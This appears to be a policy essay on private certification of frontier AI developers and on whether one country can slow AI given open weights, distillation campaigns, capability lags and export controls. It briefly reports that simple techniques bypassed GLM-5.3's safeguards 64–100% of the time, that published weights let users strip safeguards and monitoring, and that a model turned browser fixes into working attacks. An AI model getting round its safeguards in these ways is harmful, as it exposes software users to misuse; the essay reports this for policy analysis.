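*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a public commission license several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers, which would move much of this work out of government. Ball later helped draft the Action Plan at the White House.

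A developer that chose to join would be audited every year by its certifier against published standards for safety and security. In return, people harmed by somebody's misuse of its model could not sue the developer for damages. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, nor harm from the company's own use of its models. The certifier could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke the standards. The commission would regularly audit the certifiers and decide whether to renew their licences.

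Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse of a technology with so many purposes. Phone companies don't compensate victims of phone fraud, and relying on lawsuits would leave judges and juries without technical knowledge to write the first standards for AI. He expects competing certifiers to keep costs down and try new methods, including using AI to monitor AI. Certifiers could also offer salaries closer to the industry's. Developers would have a reason to show certifiers records that they withhold from the public.

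Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. The White House Accord also lets companies choose the auditors they must hire, and the companies have no legal protection to lose if an audit proves worthless.

Ball proposes making a certifier's clients share the consequences of its negligence. Suppose two developers use the same lax certifier and one of their models causes a disaster. If the commission finds the certifier negligent and revokes its licence, both developers lose their protection from lawsuits, including the one whose model did no harm. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier known to be careless. Ball also suggests limiting the proportion of a certifier's staff who come from the industry,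 making those employees sell their shares in AI companies, and keeping recent industry employees off the certifier's board.

He calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. But the commission might be afraid to use it. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its criminal conviction in 2002, only four large firms remained to audit big companies. Three years later, American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, partly because they feared losing another. There are few frontier developers, so a single certifier might cover half of them, and revoking its licence would expose all its clients to lawsuits at once. Developers that foresaw the commission's reluctance might choose the same large, lax certifier because its size protected it from revocation. Limiting how many leading developers each certifier may serve would reduce this risk, but it would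 also require enough good certifiers to cover them all.

The amount of protection also matters, because victims of misuse would lose a way to get compensation. Ball would accept protection that covers only smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then still have a direct financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, even if they were certified.

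The government would still need experts under private certification. After a disaster, the commission could revoke a licence based on the certifier's files, but it would have to repeat some of the tests itself to catch a careless certifier earlier.

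## Can one country steer AI when models and methods cross borders?

Even a government with enough staff and money can enforce its rules only on companies within its reach. Chips and data centres are hard to move, but trained models and the methods for building them are information, which crosses borders easily. If a government makes domestic developers slow down or withhold a model, the effect depends on how soon developers elsewhere can offer something similar.

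### How capability leaves a country

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it themselves. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can later change or withdraw their copy. But they can also remove the model's safeguards and run it without monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

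Distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. The rival opens accounts with the developer's service, sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, under 2% of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Developers can check who their customers are and hide a model's reasoning, but a distiller's questions may look much like those of other customers.

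Methods spread when researchers publish papers, change jobs or study one another's models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares the designs of ten open-weight models from the first two months of 2026, whose makers include American, Chinese and Canadian companies. A rival can also work out a secret method once it knows the method exists. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later and published its method.

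Some knowledge doesn't cross borders, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examines includes the full recipe for its training data. A method that works best in large training runs is also less useful to a laboratory with few chips.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most recent general estimate is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka takes a model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

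The lag in hacking ability is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures it with an Epoch AI index that combines several cybersecurity tests. In October the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 160, between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

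Government testers have made their own estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model, released in June, with American models from the previous December on general ability and from February on hacking. UK AISI tested the same model on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three newer and better-defended networks.

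| Date of estimate | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | General index (Artificial Analysis) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
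| December 2026 | Attacks on better-defended networks (UK AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

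All these estimates start when a closed model became available, so they leave out the time its developer had it privately. But a less capable model may be much cheaper to run. UK AISI paid about $85 for a full attempt at its simulated network with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and estimates that an attempt with DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost $1.19. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro got less far into the network.

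### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the accusations against each. For example, DeepSeek had allegedly run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and Z.ai had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

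Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies acknowledged distillation is a legitimate research technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

It is less clear how much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies work, and Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against Claude. But these disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes.

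In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot might have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about subjects such as general knowledge and programming, which would fit an accusation by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. But by November Moonshot had released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 on UK AISI's new networks, so if distillation had left a weakness in hacking, Moonshot fixed it within four months.

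Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting the model practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, though Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score. A model that only imitates another seldom beats it, so distillation is unlikely to explain all of Chinese laboratories' progress, though it probably helps them catch up faster, especially in general skills.

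### What a lag buys

Suppose that a government makes all its developers withhold a new model. If foreign rivals progress at their usual speed, they will match it after roughly the usual lag. They will take longer if they depend on the leading country's models and methods:

time bought = lag / share of normal progress that rivals can make alone

If rivals are four months behind and fully independent, they catch up to the leader's current level in four months. If they can make only half of their usual progress on their own, they need eight months, and if they can make only a quarter, they need 16.

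If the United States paused AI development, rivals could still distill the models already on sale. They would probably catch up after about the usual lag, then slow down because they would have no more advanced models to learn from. If the American officials who say that China's progress depends on distillation are right, a pause would slow both countries, which is an argument for American restraint. But if Chinese laboratories progress mostly on their own, a one-year American pause could leave them eight or nine months ahead.

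Restricting access to a model can give selected users a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from all but selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that models with similar abilities had arrived five months later. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

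Those five months may not show how fast Z.ai could have moved alone. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking, in the same month as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is one of the models that Z.ai allegedly distilled. A company that withholds a model gains little if a competitor sells a similar one. Government restrictions have an advantage over voluntary restraint because they can cover all of a country's developers at once.

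The time helps only if defenders use it. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that finding flaws is often easier than getting everyone to install the fixes, and that schools and water plants are especially slow (summarised in PPC Land, 2026). Delay is also becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

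Foreign developers sometimes restrain themselves. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, while giving selected security partners access. But Baptista and Chen report that it also argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools. No American agency could have made Z.ai wait longer. The Chinese government could have, but its filing system mainly checks whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable.

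A ban on American open-weight models would not currently delay the spread of AI capabilities, because it would remove Ergo from the market but leave the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Where export controls still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so controls must act at the right chokepoints. For an American model, one chokepoint is before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies. The 2025 diffusion framework would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It exempted published weights because American export rules generally don't cover information that anyone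 can obtain. Congress could require a licence to publish weights, but courts might treat that as a restriction on speech.

American export controls can affect a Chinese model only by restricting what its developer needs from abroad. Since January 2025, companies have needed a licence to send the Chinese developer Zhipu goods or technology covered by American export law. That may make Zhipu's next model harder to train, but it doesn't stop Zhipu from publishing the model or Americans from downloading it. Limiting which models American companies may use would require other laws, such as those on government purchasing.

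Controls on chips are also a poor way to stop people from running a published model. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes 4 bits, the weights fill 500 gigabytes:

10^12 parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 5 × 10^11 bytes

A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the whole model. The November rule on remote access lets a data centre rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, which is enough to run more than 90 copies of the model. Chip controls can limit how many copies a state runs at once, which matters for a large campaign of cyberattacks, but a small criminal group needs only a few copies.

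Governments have more control over hosting companies, which run open-weight models for customers who lack suitable hardware. A country could require hosts on its territory to check customers and keep safeguards on. Determined attackers would buy their own servers or use a foreign host, but casual ones might not bother.

### What states without a frontier developer can do

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrict, but they can ask for access to other countries' models, as the European Commission did with Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had reached an agreement with the company. PPC Land, citing CNBC's sources, reports that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed permission from the American government, which opposed sharing the model widely with other governments. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May.

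The Commission confirmed the Mythos agreement while its terms were still unclear. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use Anthropic's two newest models. The episode shows how little a foreign government can rely on access that Washington can withdraw. The EU's legal power to demand access, in force since August, helps when a company sells a model in Europe, but probably not when a company keeps a dangerous model off the European market, which is when officials may most want to examine it.

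Britain has done better by being useful to AI developers. Its largest AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, yet UK AISI gets early access to several developers' models because its testers find faults worth fixing. The institute costs £66 million a year, which few countries could afford, so smaller ones have reason to share the work.

Countries can work together through the international network of testing institutes, founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have tested models together in languages including Swahili, Malay and Telugu, for which an American company may have few experts to check its safeguards. Shared tests also give governments a common measure of progress. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network. NIST reports that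 GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 on average on that network, and that K3 reached step 17 a month after GLM-5.2's release.

The network cannot make companies cooperate, and China is not a member. Its members could gain some influence by accepting one another's test results, since a developer would then have a reason to submit its model once, under agreed conditions, instead of negotiating with ten governments. But members would first have to trust one another's testers with secret information.

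Countries can also bargain as a group. The EU bought COVID-19 vaccines jointly in 2020 and paid less than the United States for some of them, though its vaccination campaign began slowly. A group buying AI could ask for early access for its testers, a promise of continued service, and warning before a supplier withdraws a model. It would have to agree on its demands quickly, because after six months a free, downloadable model may be able to replace the one it is negotiating over.

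Open-weight models give these countries an alternative if talks fail. A government that runs one on its own machines can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it will be some months behind the frontier and will still depend on foreign companies to release the next version. Mozilla describes how a Swiss public consortium went further by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing its weights, data and code. Such a model is unlikely to match the frontier, but building it preserves the skills needed to judge models built elsewhere.

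### Can a few states act together?

Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that international cooperation on AI is close to impossible at present, and that competition prevents governments from steering AI even when they agree on the danger. In its account, the United States sees no reason to accept treaty limits when it could regulate its own companies. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training. Smaller powers worry about being cut off, so they seek access to AI instead of regulating it strictly, and few have copied the EU's rules.

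Control of the chip supply chain may still let a small group of countries steer AI together. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control most of the steps in making advanced AI chips. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and Huawei's foundry still lacks the most advanced machines. Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure such supply chains, includes several of these countries. Chatham House describes it as a coalition based on capabilities and economic interests that doesn't require shared values.

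The agreement on equipment shows that a few states can withhold an input from a rival, but restraining themselves is harder. The Dutch and Japanese governments only had to give up sales to one country. To limit the speed of AI, Washington would have to restrict the companies that hold most of the world's AI compute, and South Korea and Taiwan would lose some of their best customers. No supplier could impose a limit on the United States by itself, since the suppliers all rely on American technology and sell to American firms. They could try together, but they also depend on American military protection.

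Competition therefore does more to explain why governments haven't slowed AI than to show whether they could. The United States and China have received about 82% of the AI compute installed since 2022, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the compute that large training runs need. Each side could start by reporting its largest data centres, without giving access to model weights, which China refuses. The other could check the reports against satellite images of cooling equipment and, if both agreed, signals from the chips. These checks could reveal a large undeclared site but not how its owner was using the chips. They would also miss gains from better methods, so the two governments would have to revise any limit every few months.

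Chatham House expects lasting cooperation to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes politically harder than agreeing. If a closed model caused the crisis, the lag might leave the two governments only three to seven months to agree before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.
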